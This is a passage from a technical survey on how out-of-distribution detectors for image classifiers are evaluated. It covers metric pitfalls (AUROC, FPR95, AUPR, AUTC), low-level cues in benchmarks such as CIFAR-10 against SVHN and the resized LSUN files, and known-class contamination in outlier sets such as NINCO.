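Gutbrod and colleagues compute AUPR twice, once with ID as the positive class and once with OOD, and report the harmonic mean. This treats both classes alike, but the result still depends on the ratio of ID to OOD images. Adding the extra ID images lowers detector A's harmonic mean from 71% to 23%.

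### When outliers are rare

Suppose that one input in 1,000 is an outlier and a detector has an FPR95 of 50%. In a set of 1,000 inputs, the threshold flags 5% of the 999 ID images, which makes about 50 false alarms. The detector catches the one outlier half the time, so on average about 1% of its alarms are correct.

For any share of outliers $\pi$, the precision at this threshold is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,(1 - \text{FPR95})}{\pi\,(1 - \text{FPR95}) + 0.05\,(1 - \pi)}$$

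Even a detector with an FPR95 of zero, which catches every outlier, still raises the 50 false alarms, so only 2% of its alarms are right. For half of the alarms to be right, even a detector that missed no outliers could flag at most about one ID image in 1,000. FPR95 does not measure how many outliers a detector would catch at such a strict threshold.

If the 50% came from a paper that treats outliers as positive, the result would be worse. The detector would catch 95% of the outliers but flag half of the ID images, raising about 500 false alarms for each outlier it caught.

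The share of a detector's alarms that are correct depends on how common outliers are, which is easy to overlook with benchmark data. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images and the SVHN test set has 26,032, so outliers make up most of the combined set. At the FPR95 of 78.3% that Hein and colleagues measured, a detector would flag about 5,650 SVHN images and 500 CIFAR-10 images, and 92% of its alarms would be correct. If one input in 1,000 were an SVHN image, 0.4% of its alarms would be correct at the same threshold.

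Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after each alarm. A person can look over 50 of every 1,000 photographs without much trouble, but a vehicle that brakes at every alarm could not operate with that many.

*GOLD* and *What Information Matters?* both warn that AUROC can be too optimistic when outliers are rare, and recommend AUPR in such cases. The warning is reasonable because a high AUROC does not mean that most alarms will be right, although AUROC does not change with the share of outliers. AUPR corrects for this only if the test has a realistic share of outliers, and one in six is still far more than one in 1,000. The 2025 graph survey reports average precision separately for each share of outliers, so readers can pick the case closest to their own.

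### Choosing a threshold

AUROC summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds, but anyone deploying the detector must choose one. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, makes this criticism and reports FPR95 and detection delay alongside AUROC. In its harder cases, the three measures rank detectors differently, so the choice of detector depends on which measure matters most.

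The usual defence of AUROC is that a fixed threshold would be arbitrary. *STOOD-X methodology* (2025), which proposes a detector based on statistical tests, argues that AUROC avoids bias from the choice of threshold, and notes that it is the standard metric on OpenOOD's online leaderboard. Avoiding that choice is a good reason to use AUROC when the application is unknown. But AUROC gives thresholds that flag half of all ID images as much weight as any others, and few operators would tolerate so many false alarms.

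AUROC also does not show how precisely one must set the threshold. A detector that scores every ID image 0.49 and every outlier 0.51 has an AUROC of 100%, and so does one that scores them 0.1 and 0.9. But the first misses every outlier at a threshold of 0.52, while the second works perfectly at any threshold between 0.1 and 0.9.

The area under the threshold curve (AUTC) is meant to capture this difference. At each threshold $t$, take the share of ID images flagged and the share of outliers missed. AUTC is the average of the areas under these two curves, which is how pytorch-ood computes it, and lower values are better. For scores between 0 and 1, it has a simple form:

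$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1}{2}\int_0^1 \big[\,P(S > t \mid \text{ID}) + P(S \le t \mid \text{OOD})\,\big]\,dt = \frac{1 + \mu_{\text{ID}} - \mu_{\text{OOD}}}{2}$$

where $\mu_{\text{ID}}$ and $\mu_{\text{OOD}}$ are the mean scores. The second step holds because the area under $P(S > t)$ equals the mean of $S$. The detector with the narrow gap has an AUTC of 0.49, and the other has 0.1.

A weakness of AUTC is that it depends on how the scores are scaled, unlike AUROC and FPR95. Scores such as energy do not lie between 0 and 1, so a tester must rescale them, for instance by mapping the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1. Detectors A and B then both have an AUTC of 0.29. Raising the score of detector B's most abnormal outlier from 30 to 300 worsens its AUTC to 0.39, because the rescaling squeezes all the other scores together. The order of the images does not change, and neither does any decision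 at a threshold between 19 and 20.

*What Information Matters?* lists FPR95 among the threshold-independent metrics. FPR95 does use a threshold, but the test scores determine it, so the tester doesn't have to choose one. An operator has to set the threshold using earlier images. If the camera or lighting then changes, the detector may accept far fewer than 95% of ID images, and the published FPR95 no longer describes its performance.

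### Averages over outlier sets

Most papers average their results over several outlier sets, which can hide a set on which the detector does worse than chance. In tests by Gutbrod and colleagues, the detector SCALE had an average AUROC of 59.7% on near-OOD images, which suggests a weak but working detector. Its AUROC was 84.3% on brain scans, 55.7% on tissue samples and only 39.0% on videos of gallbladder surgery, where it usually rated an outlier as more normal than an ID image.

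The surgical data also show how this can happen. The surgical instrument classifier's top probability averaged 79% on ID images it labelled "grasper" and 94% on robotic instruments from another dataset that it gave the same label. Detectors based on the classifier's output had an average AUROC of 33.7% on that dataset.

An average also depends on which outlier sets a tester includes. Rozumnyi and colleagues ran a strong classifier, EVA02-L, on 11 established sets and reported the result of the best of 21 detectors on each. The FPR95 ranged from 1.2% on plant photographs to 48.2% on the hardest set. The mean is 22.6%, but without the three hardest sets it would be about 16%. Reporting the worst result next to the mean would reveal such a choice.

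### Sampling error

FPR95 is a proportion, so its sampling error is easy to estimate. With a fixed threshold and $n$ outliers, of which a share $p$ would be accepted in the long run, Rozumnyi and colleagues give the standard error as

$$\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}} \le \frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}}$$

For their own set of 655 outliers, this is at most 1.95 points. They also checked the effect of size by drawing 1,000 random subsets of 655 images from each of the larger outlier sets. The average over the subsets was within 0.13 points of the full result, and the standard deviation across subsets was 1.4 to 1.8 points. A small outlier set therefore makes FPR95 noisier without pushing it up or down.

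The formula leaves out the error from estimating the threshold on a finite sample of ID images. With 10,000 ID test images, the true share of ID images that the threshold accepts has a standard error of about 0.2 points around 95%. If the scores follow bell curves and the AUROC is 90%, each point of error in that share moves FPR95 by almost four points, so the threshold adds about 0.8 points of error to it. With 1,000 ID images, the threshold adds about 2.6 points.

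AUROC usually has less sampling error than FPR95. Ignoring sampling error from the ID images, its standard error is at most $\sqrt{A(1-A)/n}$ for an AUROC of $A$ and $n$ outliers, or 1.4 points for an AUROC of 84.2% with 655 outliers. With EVA02-L, the best detector's AUROC was 84.2% on the new set from Rozumnyi and colleagues and 83.3% on the hardest older set, a gap too small to show which set is harder. The best FPR95 values were 65.0% and 48.2%, a gap far larger than the sampling error, although the best detector differed by set and metric.

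Rankings of detectors are less reliable than comparisons of outlier sets. On the same 655 images, the best detector beat the second best by 2.1 points of FPR95 for ResNet-50 and by 2.8 points for DINOv3-7B, the largest classifier. Because both detectors score the same images, the margin of error for each lead depends on how often the two disagree. If they disagreed on 10% of the outliers, the 95% margin would be about ±2.4 points, and only the DINOv3-7B lead would exceed it. At 20%, the margin would be about ±3.4 points, and neither lead would be distinguishable from chance.

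None of these formulas covers variation between training runs. Two networks with the same design and training data can end up with different weights because training starts from random values and shuffles the images. Testing one trained network on new subsets of test images does not measure how much these differences affect the result. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich averaged their main results over ten runs, which reduces this source of error, but without the spread between runs, readers cannot tell whether a lead of one or two points would survive retraining.

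## Dataset pairs and the low-level cues they contain

To build an outlier set, a tester picks a public dataset whose labels are not among the classifier's classes, converts its images to the classifier's input size and number of colour channels, and marks them all as OOD. A CIFAR classifier takes images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) resized faces and handwritten characters to that format and repeated the single channel of grey images to fill all three.

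Marking a whole dataset as OOD is risky because some of its images may show known classes. Converting the images to the classifier's input format can also leave traces in the pixels. For example, copying MNIST's single grey channel into three to match CIFAR gives every pixel identical red, green and blue values. A rule that flags such images as OOD would catch all of MNIST, and its only false alarms would be CIFAR photographs that have no colour. It would get an excellent AUROC without using any information about what the images show.

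### How CIFAR-10 against SVHN became a standard pair

The ODIN paper, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (June 2017), used outliers from Tiny ImageNet, LSUN, noise and iSUN, a set of 8,925 photographs from SUN. Neither it nor Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 paper used SVHN. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, November 2017) tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on SVHN and an SVHN classifier on CIFAR-10, an early use of the pair, though perhaps not the first.

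SVHN is convenient to pair with CIFAR-10 because its images are already 32 by 32 pixels and in colour, and its digit classes don't overlap with CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. The pair seems to have become standard through repeated use. In 2019, Serrà and colleagues listed eight published results for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, with AUROCs from 42% to 100%. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) call it a popular benchmark in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, and Zhang and colleagues include it in OpenOOD v1.5.

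### The resized LSUN and Tiny ImageNet files

LSUN and Tiny ImageNet photographs are larger than CIFAR's 32 by 32 pixel images, so the ODIN paper introduced two smaller versions of each set. One contains a random 32 by 32 crop of each photograph, and the other contains the whole photograph shrunk to that size. These versions became popular test sets for CIFAR classifiers.

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, pointed out that the shrunken images contain artificial noise, which is visible to the eye. They blamed a faulty resizing operation and cited a Twitter post that had reported the same problem. They did not name the exact fault, but a common one is to drop pixels instead of averaging them. Take a row of eight pixels with these brightness values:

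80, 120, 100, 100, 130, 70, 60, 140

Averaging each pair of pixels gives 100, 100, 100, 100, a smooth grey. Keeping only the first pixel of each pair gives 80, 100, 130, 60, which turns the fine texture of the original into large jumps between neighbouring pixels.

Tack and colleagues measured such jumps with the total variation of an image, which is the sum of squared differences between neighbouring values:

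$$\text{TV}(x) = \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{neighbours}} (x_i - x_j)^2$$

The averaged row has a total variation of 0, and the other has $20^2 + 30^2 + 70^2 = 6{,}200$. Their detector score is the distance from the average over the $M$ training images:

$$S_{\text{smooth}}(x) = \left|\,\text{TV}(x) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \text{TV}(x_m)\right|$$

This smoothness score needs no neural network and no class labels.

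They also rebuilt both sets with PyTorch's standard resizing function. The new LSUN set has 1,000 photographs from each of its ten scene classes. The new ImageNet set has 10,000 photographs from ImageNet-30, a 30-class subset of ImageNet, excluding the four classes that overlap with CIFAR-10. The table gives the AUROC of the smoothness score and of MSP, with CIFAR-10 as the known dataset. MSP uses an ordinarily trained classifier.

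| Outliers | Smoothness score | MSP |
|---|---|---|
| LSUN, original files | 95.7% | 90.7% |
| LSUN, rebuilt | 44.1% | 87.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet, original files | 90.5% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet, rebuilt | 52.8% | 87.4% |
| SVHN | 85.9% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.1% | 85.8% |

A sum of pixel differences beat a trained classifier on the original files but was close to chance on the rebuilt sets. MSP lost only 3.2 points on the rebuilt LSUN set and 0.9 on the rebuilt ImageNet set.

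Other detectors lost much more. The first four methods in the next table learn from CIFAR-10 images without class labels. Rotation prediction trains a network to recognise how far an image has been turned, and a variant adds shifts. GOAD also learns from transformed images. Tack and colleagues' CSI trains a network to tell an image apart from other images and from rotated copies of itself. The methods in the last three rows use class labels and MSP. "Supervised contrastive" means training with a contrastive loss like the one Sun and colleagues used.

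| Method | LSUN, original → rebuilt | Tiny ImageNet, original → ImageNet, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation prediction | 89.2 → 77.7 | 90.5 → 83.2 |
| Rotation and shift prediction | 92.8 → 81.6 | 94.2 → 86.7 |
| GOAD | 89.3 → 78.8 | 91.8 → 83.3 |
| CSI | 97.5 → 90.3 | 97.6 → 93.3 |
| Ordinary classifier | 90.7 → 87.5 | 88.3 → 87.4 |
| Supervised contrastive | 92.8 → 91.6 | 91.4 → 90.5 |
| CSI with labels | 96.3 → 92.1 | 96.2 → 92.4 |

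The fault changed the methods' ranking as well as their scores. On the original LSUN files, rotation and shift prediction was two points ahead of the ordinary classifier and tied with the supervised contrastive one. On the rebuilt set, it was six points behind the ordinary classifier and ten behind the supervised contrastive one. CSI stayed ahead of the other label-free methods, but even its share of wrongly ordered pairs on LSUN rose from 2.5% to 9.7%.

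Resizing may not explain all of these losses, because Tack and colleagues also changed the photographs. They switched from LSUN's test images to training images of the same ten scenes, and from ImageNet images in 200 classes to images in 26. The LSUN column is better evidence about the noise because its photographs changed less.

The correction also raises doubt about ODIN's results. ODIN divides the logits by a large temperature and slightly changes each image to raise its top probability. With a CIFAR-10 classifier, it reduced FPR95 on the shrunken LSUN images from 33.6% for MSP to 3.8%. Tack and colleagues did not rerun it on the rebuilt set. But ODIN also reduced FPR95 from 39.3% to 8.7% on the LSUN patches, which had not been shrunk, so the resizing fault cannot explain the whole gain.

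The patches may have their own cue, since a small cut-out shows a piece of wall or sky where a CIFAR photograph shows a whole object. The ODIN paper measured the distances between the image sets using raw pixel values. The patches tended to be further from CIFAR-100 than the shrunken images were, and outliers were generally easier to detect the further their set was from CIFAR-100.

The faulty LSUN files remained in use for some time. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Class Labels* (Cohen, Abutbul and Hoshen, 2021) reported results on both versions of LSUN and noted the artifacts in the older one. OpenOOD v1.5 does not include LSUN among its outlier datasets for CIFAR. In papers published between these two, "LSUN" may mean either version, and the choice can change AUROC by more than ten points.

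### Generative models and the simplicity of SVHN

SVHN images needed no resizing for CIFAR classifiers, yet the smoothness score reaches 85.9% on them. Research on generative models helps explain this. These models learn the probability density, or likelihood, of their training images, and many researchers expected them to give unfamiliar images a low likelihood.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that generative models trained on CIFAR-10 can assign higher likelihoods to SVHN's images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 test images. They trained Glow, a model that computes exact likelihoods, on CIFAR-10 and reported the results in bits per dimension. This is the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 test images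 averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and SVHN images 2.39, a difference of about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 values of an image. Two other kinds of generative model also assigned SVHN the higher likelihood. However, a model trained on SVHN did not assign CIFAR-10 the higher likelihood.

A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Fit a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 to some training data. For other data with mean 0 and variance $v$, the average log-density under that curve is

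$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi) - \tfrac{v}{2}$$

Under a one-dimensional Gaussian fitted to training data with a variance of 1, the average log-likelihood is −1.42 for the training data and −1.17 for data with the same mean and a variance of 0.5. The second group gets the higher likelihood because it lies closer to the peak, although the model was not trained on it.

Nalisnick and colleagues made the same argument for images. They approximated the log-likelihood around the mean image and assumed that both datasets share that mean, which is roughly true of CIFAR-10 and SVHN. For a simplified version of Glow, the expected advantage of SVHN is then

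$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left[12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right]$$

The three numbers are the amounts by which the pixel variance of CIFAR-10 exceeds that of SVHN in each colour channel, $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_3$ depend on the model's weights, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the Gaussian to which Glow maps the images. Because the $\alpha$ terms are squared, they cannot be negative, so the approximation predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN with practically any weights. The approximation is crude, as the paper acknowledges, but it correctly predicts that lowering the variance by moving all pixel values towards mid-grey raises the likelihood for both datasets.

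Serrà and colleagues proposed a broader explanation, that these models give high likelihoods to simple images. They averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks, which made the images steadily simpler, and the likelihood rose at each step. They then estimated the complexity of real images by their file size after lossless compression, such as PNG. Across 12 datasets, the correlation between file size and log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10.

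Glow had an AUROC of 8.3% on SVHN when low likelihood was treated as the sign of an outlier. Using file size alone, flagging large files gave 7.7%. Flagging small files instead gives 92.3%, higher than the 88.6% that Tack and colleagues measured for MSP. On CIFAR-100, file size was no better than chance, at 48.3%.

The 92.3% slightly overstates how well the rule works, because the rule requires knowing beforehand that the outliers will be simpler than the known images. A fairer rule flags images that are unusual in either direction. The smoothness score does this, and so does the distance of an image's log-likelihood from the training average, which gave Serrà and colleagues 84.5% on SVHN.

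That rule resembles a test from a follow-up by Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. In high dimensions, almost all samples from a distribution can lie away from its point of highest density. For instance, samples from a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions lie about 55 units from the centre, where the density is highest. An image with an extremely high likelihood can therefore be as untypical as one with a low likelihood.

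Serrà and colleagues subtracted the image's compressed size, in bits per dimension, from the negative log-likelihood, which raised Glow's AUROC on SVHN from 8.3% to 95.0% and on CIFAR-100 from 58.2% to 73.6%. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that image complexity also strongly affects the likelihoods of diffusion models, and proposed a correction.

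Simplicity alone is enough to separate most pairs of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images, because SVHN's house numbers are visually simpler than CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. A detector that responds to simplicity can score above 90% or below 10%, depending on whether it treats simple images as outliers or as normal.

### Whether detectors rely on the cue

A detector may not use a cue even if that cue is enough to separate two datasets. The rebuilt LSUN set comes close to testing directly whether a detector relies on the noise, since it removes the noise and largely keeps the subject matter. SVHN can't be rebuilt this way because the photographs themselves are simple, but a tester can alter the images so that they still show digits.

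Yoon and colleagues did this for 14 detectors. They changed the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of SVHN images in one test, and shifted, rotated, scaled or sheared them in another. In a third test, they trained an image generator on SVHN and let it produce new house numbers. Each time, a search algorithm looked for the versions that the detector rated as most normal. These are the AUROCs for the six detectors that scored above 99% on the unaltered images:

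| Detector | Unaltered | Colour changes | Shifts and rotations | Generated digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 99.3% | 48.4% | 74.7% | 16.9% |
| SNGP | 99.4% | 89.2% | 76.1% | 48.8% |
| ATOM | 99.6% | 97.4% | 90.8% | 61.6% |
| Outlier exposure | 99.7% | 95.3% | 75.1% | 62.0% |
| ROWL | 99.7% | 96.9% | 67.5% | 65.9% |
| CSI | 99.8% | 99.2% | 94.0% | 89.3% |

SNGP, ATOM and ROWL change how the classifier learns. The six detectors' scores differ by half a point on the standard test and by more than 70 points on generated digits. The colour column is the most informative, because a digit with different contrast is still a digit. The Mahalanobis detector fell to chance there, so its 99.3% must have depended heavily on the colours and contrast of the original photographs. CSI's score hardly changed. These are worst cases found by a deliberate search, and a random change of colour would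 lower the scores less.

An experiment by Lee and colleagues shows that near-perfect detection of SVHN images may not extend to other datasets. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to give uniform probabilities on SVHN images, which show house numbers. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the share of SVHN images it flagged rose from 13.7% to 99.8%, but the share of LSUN scene images it flagged fell from 14.0% to 10.5%. However, an SVHN classifier trained to give uniform probabilities on CIFAR-10 photographs flagged practically all LSUN images.

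### Easy pairs as a minimum check

Researchers usually keep SVHN because a detector for animals and vehicles should reject house numbers, and one that can't has clearly failed. The likelihood results support keeping it. Glow's AUROC of 58.2% on CIFAR-100 would have suggested only a weak detector, but its 8.3% on SVHN, an easy pair, revealed that the score often ranks images backwards.

A detector can reasonably use image simplicity as a cue if the outliers in its application really are simpler than the known images, although some researchers hold that only semantic shift should count. This defence does not apply to the shrunken LSUN images, because their noise came from the testers' own processing. A user's photographs would not contain that noise unless somebody repeated the mistake.

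Passing the check shows much less than failing it, because any difference between the two collections can produce a high AUROC. Hein and colleagues measured an AUROC of 85.0% for MSP, which is below the 92.3% for file size. These figures can be compared across papers because file size does not depend on a classifier. Detectors above 99% must be using more than file size, but Yoon and colleagues' results show that the extra information need not be about digits.

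Testers can quickly compute the smoothness score and compressed file size for every outlier set and report them next to MSP. Testers can also use them to see on which sets a good result is harder to attribute to low-level cues. Both are close to chance on CIFAR-100, so neither can account for MSP's 85.8% there.

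## Outlier test sets that contain known classes

CIFAR-10 has a class for dogs, and six of the 200 classes in Tiny ImageNet are dog breeds. A test that uses Tiny ImageNet as the outlier set for a CIFAR-10 classifier labels all of those dogs as outliers, so it counts an error when a detector correctly accepts a golden retriever. The presence of such images in an outlier set is called contamination. It is worse in tests of ImageNet-1K classifiers, because their 1,000 classes cover a good part of what people photograph.

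### How contamination changes the metrics

Suppose that a share $c$ of the outlier set shows known classes. A detector accepts a share $f$ of the real outliers and a share $a$ of the contaminated images. The measured FPR95 is then

$$\text{FPR95} = (1-c)\,f + c\,a$$

A perfect detector accepts no truly OOD images ($f = 0$) and, at the usual threshold, accepts about 95% of the images that show known classes. If $c = 20\%$ of the outlier test set shows known classes, its FPR95 is 19%, and it could lower that figure only by rejecting more images of known classes. Contamination also limits AUROC. The detector ranks a contaminated image above an ID image half the time, and these pairs make up a fifth of all pairs, so its AUROC is 90%.

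Contamination also shrinks the gap between detectors. Suppose an outlier set has $c = 60\%$, and two detectors accept 20% and 40% of the real outliers. If both accept 95% of the contaminated images, their FPR95 values are 65% and 73%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 8. The ranking can even reverse if the second detector misses many known objects in the background. If it accepts only half of the contaminated images, its FPR95 is 46%, and it appears much better than the first.

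### Relabelling the CIFAR tests

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, sorted the usual outlier sets for CIFAR classifiers by what the images show. They first picked out whole classes that match a known class, such as the six dog breeds and three kinds of cat in Tiny ImageNet. Then they searched the remaining classes for individual images that show a known object. They moved both to the ID side of the test instead of deleting them. The resulting benchmark is called SCOOD or SC-OOD.

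| Outlier set | Images | Moved to ID for CIFAR-10 | Moved to ID for CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 10,000 | 1,207 | 2,502 |
| LSUN | 10,000 | 2 | 2,429 |
| Places365 | 36,500 | 1,305 | 2,727 |

No images were moved from SVHN, Textures or the other CIFAR dataset. Contamination depends as much on the classifier as on the outlier set. For example, LSUN is clean for CIFAR-10 but not for CIFAR-100, which has classes such as bed and chair that appear in LSUN's many images of bedrooms and classrooms.

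In the old tests, MCD, which trains a classifier with two output layers on auxiliary outliers, had an FPR95 of 0.01% with CIFAR-10 as the known data and Tiny ImageNet as the outliers. About 12% of those outliers show known classes, so a detector that recognised them would have had an FPR95 of around 11%. MCD must have rejected practically all of these images, including the dogs and cats, which suggests that it had learned to tell the two datasets apart.

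On the relabelled test, MCD's FPR95 rose to 68.6%, ODIN's rose from 0.46% to 55.0%, and energy's rose from 1.56% to 50.6%. Relabelling one image in eight can cause increases this large because of how the threshold is set. The ID side now has 11,207 images, and the threshold must accept 95% of them, or 10,647. A detector that accepts all 10,000 CIFAR images must still accept 647 of the 1,207 ID images from Tiny ImageNet, or 54%. If it can't tell these 1,207 from the other Tiny ImageNet images, it also accepts 54% of the real outliers.

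But the same calculation predicts an AUROC of about 95%, and the reported values are between 88.8% and 90.4%. So the two tests probably differed in something besides the labels, perhaps in how the images were resized.

Yang and colleagues also proposed UDG, a training method that uses unlabelled images and tries to identify the ones that show known classes. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, UDG's average FPR95 over the six relabelled sets was 36.2%, compared with 50.5% for outlier exposure with the same unlabelled images. Those images came from the Tiny ImageNet training set, so both methods were trained on images from the same dataset as one of the six test sets.

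### The four outlier sets from MOS

The most widely used outlier sets for ImageNet-1K come from *MOS*, in which Huang and Li (2021) assembled four sets to test their detector on large photographs. The detector divides the 1,000 classes into eight groups, such as animals and plants, and adds an "others" class to each. It flags an image if every group assigns it to "others" with high probability.

| Outlier set | What Huang and Li selected | Images | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, MOS |
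|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 110 plant classes | 10,000 | 63.7% | 9.3% |
| SUN | 50 nature-related scene classes | 10,000 | 80.0% | 40.6% |
| Places | 50 scene classes | 10,000 | 81.4% | 49.5% |
| Textures | The whole dataset | 5,640 | 82.7% | 60.4% |

Huang and Li chose the classes by hand and wrote that none of the concepts overlap with ImageNet-1K. However, they checked class names, and a photograph can contain things that its class name doesn't mention.

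In one study, the average FPR95 of MSP rose from 17.3% to 76.9% as the number of known classes grew from 50 to 1,000. The researchers took this as evidence that detection gets harder with more classes. Contamination may account for part of the rise, since some images in the outlier test set may belong to the added classes. For example, a photograph of a beach is no longer a real outlier once the classifier has a seashore class.

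### Counting the known objects

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) looked through 400 random images from each of the popular outlier sets for ImageNet-1K. They left out unclear cases, which made up at most 6.7% of any sample. In Places, 59.5% of the remaining images showed a known class.

Outlier test sets can contain known classes in two ways. In categorical contamination, a class of the outlier set is also a known class or part of one. Places has a class "hayfield" and ImageNet-1K has "hay", and the Places class "underwater" mostly shows coral reefs and scuba divers, both known classes. In incidental contamination, the outlier class is not a known class, but some of its images also show an object from one. The striped images in Textures include zebras, and a picture labeled "table knife" may also show a plate.

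Several of the sets draw on ImageNet-21K, the collection of about 21,000 classes from which ImageNet-1K comes, and treat every class outside the 1,000 known ones as an outlier. But the remaining classes can overlap with known ones. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a tree, and a remaining class can be broader or narrower than a known one, as "bobwhite quail" is a kind of "quail". Other overlaps do not appear in the tree. WordNet does not list "police dog" as a relative of "German shepherd", although most of the "police dog" pictures show German shepherds.

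Rozumnyi and colleagues later ran EVA02-L on both the cleaned samples and the full sets. The table gives the lowest FPR95 of any detector on each.

| Outlier set | Known classes in sample | Best FPR95, full set | Best FPR95, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 18.0% | 12.3% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
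| 360OpenSet | 26.9% | 11.9% | 7.2% |
| IN1k-OOD | 32.1% | 48.2% | 35.7% |
| COOD | 38.2% | 13.8% | 9.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% |

The average falls from 22.6% to 12.2%, so contamination caused nearly half of the measured error. The cleaned samples contain only 151 to 383 images each, so individual values can be off by several points.

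With 59.5% contamination, a perfect detector would have an FPR95 of about 57% on Places, yet MOS reached 49.5% and the best detector 25.3%. According to the formula, the best detector can have accepted at most about 36% of the images that show a known class. On COOD the figure is 22%. So the detectors flag most of the contaminated images, probably because the known object is often small, partly hidden or in the background. Contamination therefore inflates FPR95 less than its rate alone would imply, but a detector that misses known objects can get the lowest FPR95 on such a set.

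Bitterwolf and colleagues show that known classes in an outlier test set can count against a stronger classifier. One photograph from such a set shows a flying fox, a kind of bat, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges, a known class, with a probability above the threshold, which counted as an error. The older ResNet-50 mistook the scene for a squirrel monkey, but with such low probability that the detector flagged the image as an outlier, which counted as a success.

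In tests of two detectors with the same vision transformer, removing images of known classes from Species, a set of animals, plants and fungi, lowered the FPR95 of MSP by 25.6 points and that of the Mahalanobis detector by 33.2. On Places, the reductions were 19.6 and 26.3 points. The Mahalanobis detector improved more on both sets, so the contaminated versions had understated its lead over MSP.

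### NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that building a clean and difficult outlier set requires looking at every image, because automatic filtering would need a detector that already solves the problem the set is meant to test. So they built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects) by hand. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes, 35 of which come from Species and the rest from food photographs, scenes, household objects and new web searches.

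For each candidate class, they first checked definitions to make sure it lay outside all 1,000 known classes. They interpreted the known classes broadly. For example, they excluded Sumatran orangutans because the known class is called "orangutan", even though its scientific name covers only the Bornean species. They accepted the northern elephant seal because it is not a sea lion. They then inspected every image next to a vision transformer's five most probable classes, which served as a reminder, and removed any image that showed or might show a known object. A drawback of this reminder is that the objects the transformer failed to recognise were also the easiest for a person to miss.

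Detectors ranked differently on NINCO than on the older sets. With a pretrained vision transformer, ViM, which combines features and logits, was the best detector on the older sets, but the Mahalanobis detector was best on NINCO, where a variant called relative Mahalanobis rose from sixth place to second. The ranking of classifiers also changed. With MSP, vision transformers pretrained on image-caption pairs did best on the older sets, but ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, overtook them on NINCO. Cleaning is not the only possible cause of these changes, because NINCO also has different outliers from the older sets.

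The best combination, a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis detector, had an average FPR95 of 27.5% over the 64 classes, compared with 51.9% for MSP. The rate varied widely between classes. The detector accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier often mistook for sea lions, and 84% of the donuts, which it mistook for bagels.

NINCO comes with 17 sets of artificial images that any detector should reject. A detector fails one of these tests if it accepts more than 10% of the images. Some sets contain plain black, white and grey images, which a broken or covered camera could easily produce. With a pretrained ConvNeXt-B, the Mahalanobis detector accepted all of these plain images, while MSP rejected them all.

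*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses NINCO and calls it a reliable benchmark because its images were manually inspected. It also uses ImageNet-OOD, a hand-checked set of 31,807 images.

### Fi-ImageNet-1k

Even hand-checked outliers usually come from a different collection than the in-distribution images. To keep detectors from relying on differences between the collections, Rozumnyi and colleagues took their outliers from mislabelled images in the ImageNet-1K validation set.

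The candidates came from *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), which relabelled the validation set and found about 12% of the original labels incorrect. The annotators left 2,597 of the 50,000 images without a class, marking 474 as showing none of the classes and the other 2,123 as uncertain.

Rozumnyi and colleagues then examined all 2,597 again. For each image the annotators had five aids:

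- a description by the language model GPT-5.4
- the results of a reverse image search
- the original label
- the known classes that a vision-language model considered closest
- the known classes that earlier annotators had often confused with the original label

Two annotators independently labeled each image as an outlier, a known class or ambiguous, and had to name the object in any image they labeled an outlier. If they agreed, the label was final. If not, a third annotator joined them, and the image counted as ambiguous unless all three agreed.

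| Earlier mark | Outlier | Known class | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the classes | 205 | 197 | 72 |
| Uncertain | 450 | 765 | 908 |
| Total | 655 | 962 | 980 |

The 655 outliers show 522 different things, and 358 of them are closely related to the original label, such as a black-footed cat labelled "lynx" or a concert tuba labelled "French horn". Others are less closely related, such as a cloudy sky labelled "wool". The 962 images with a known class went back to the ID set.

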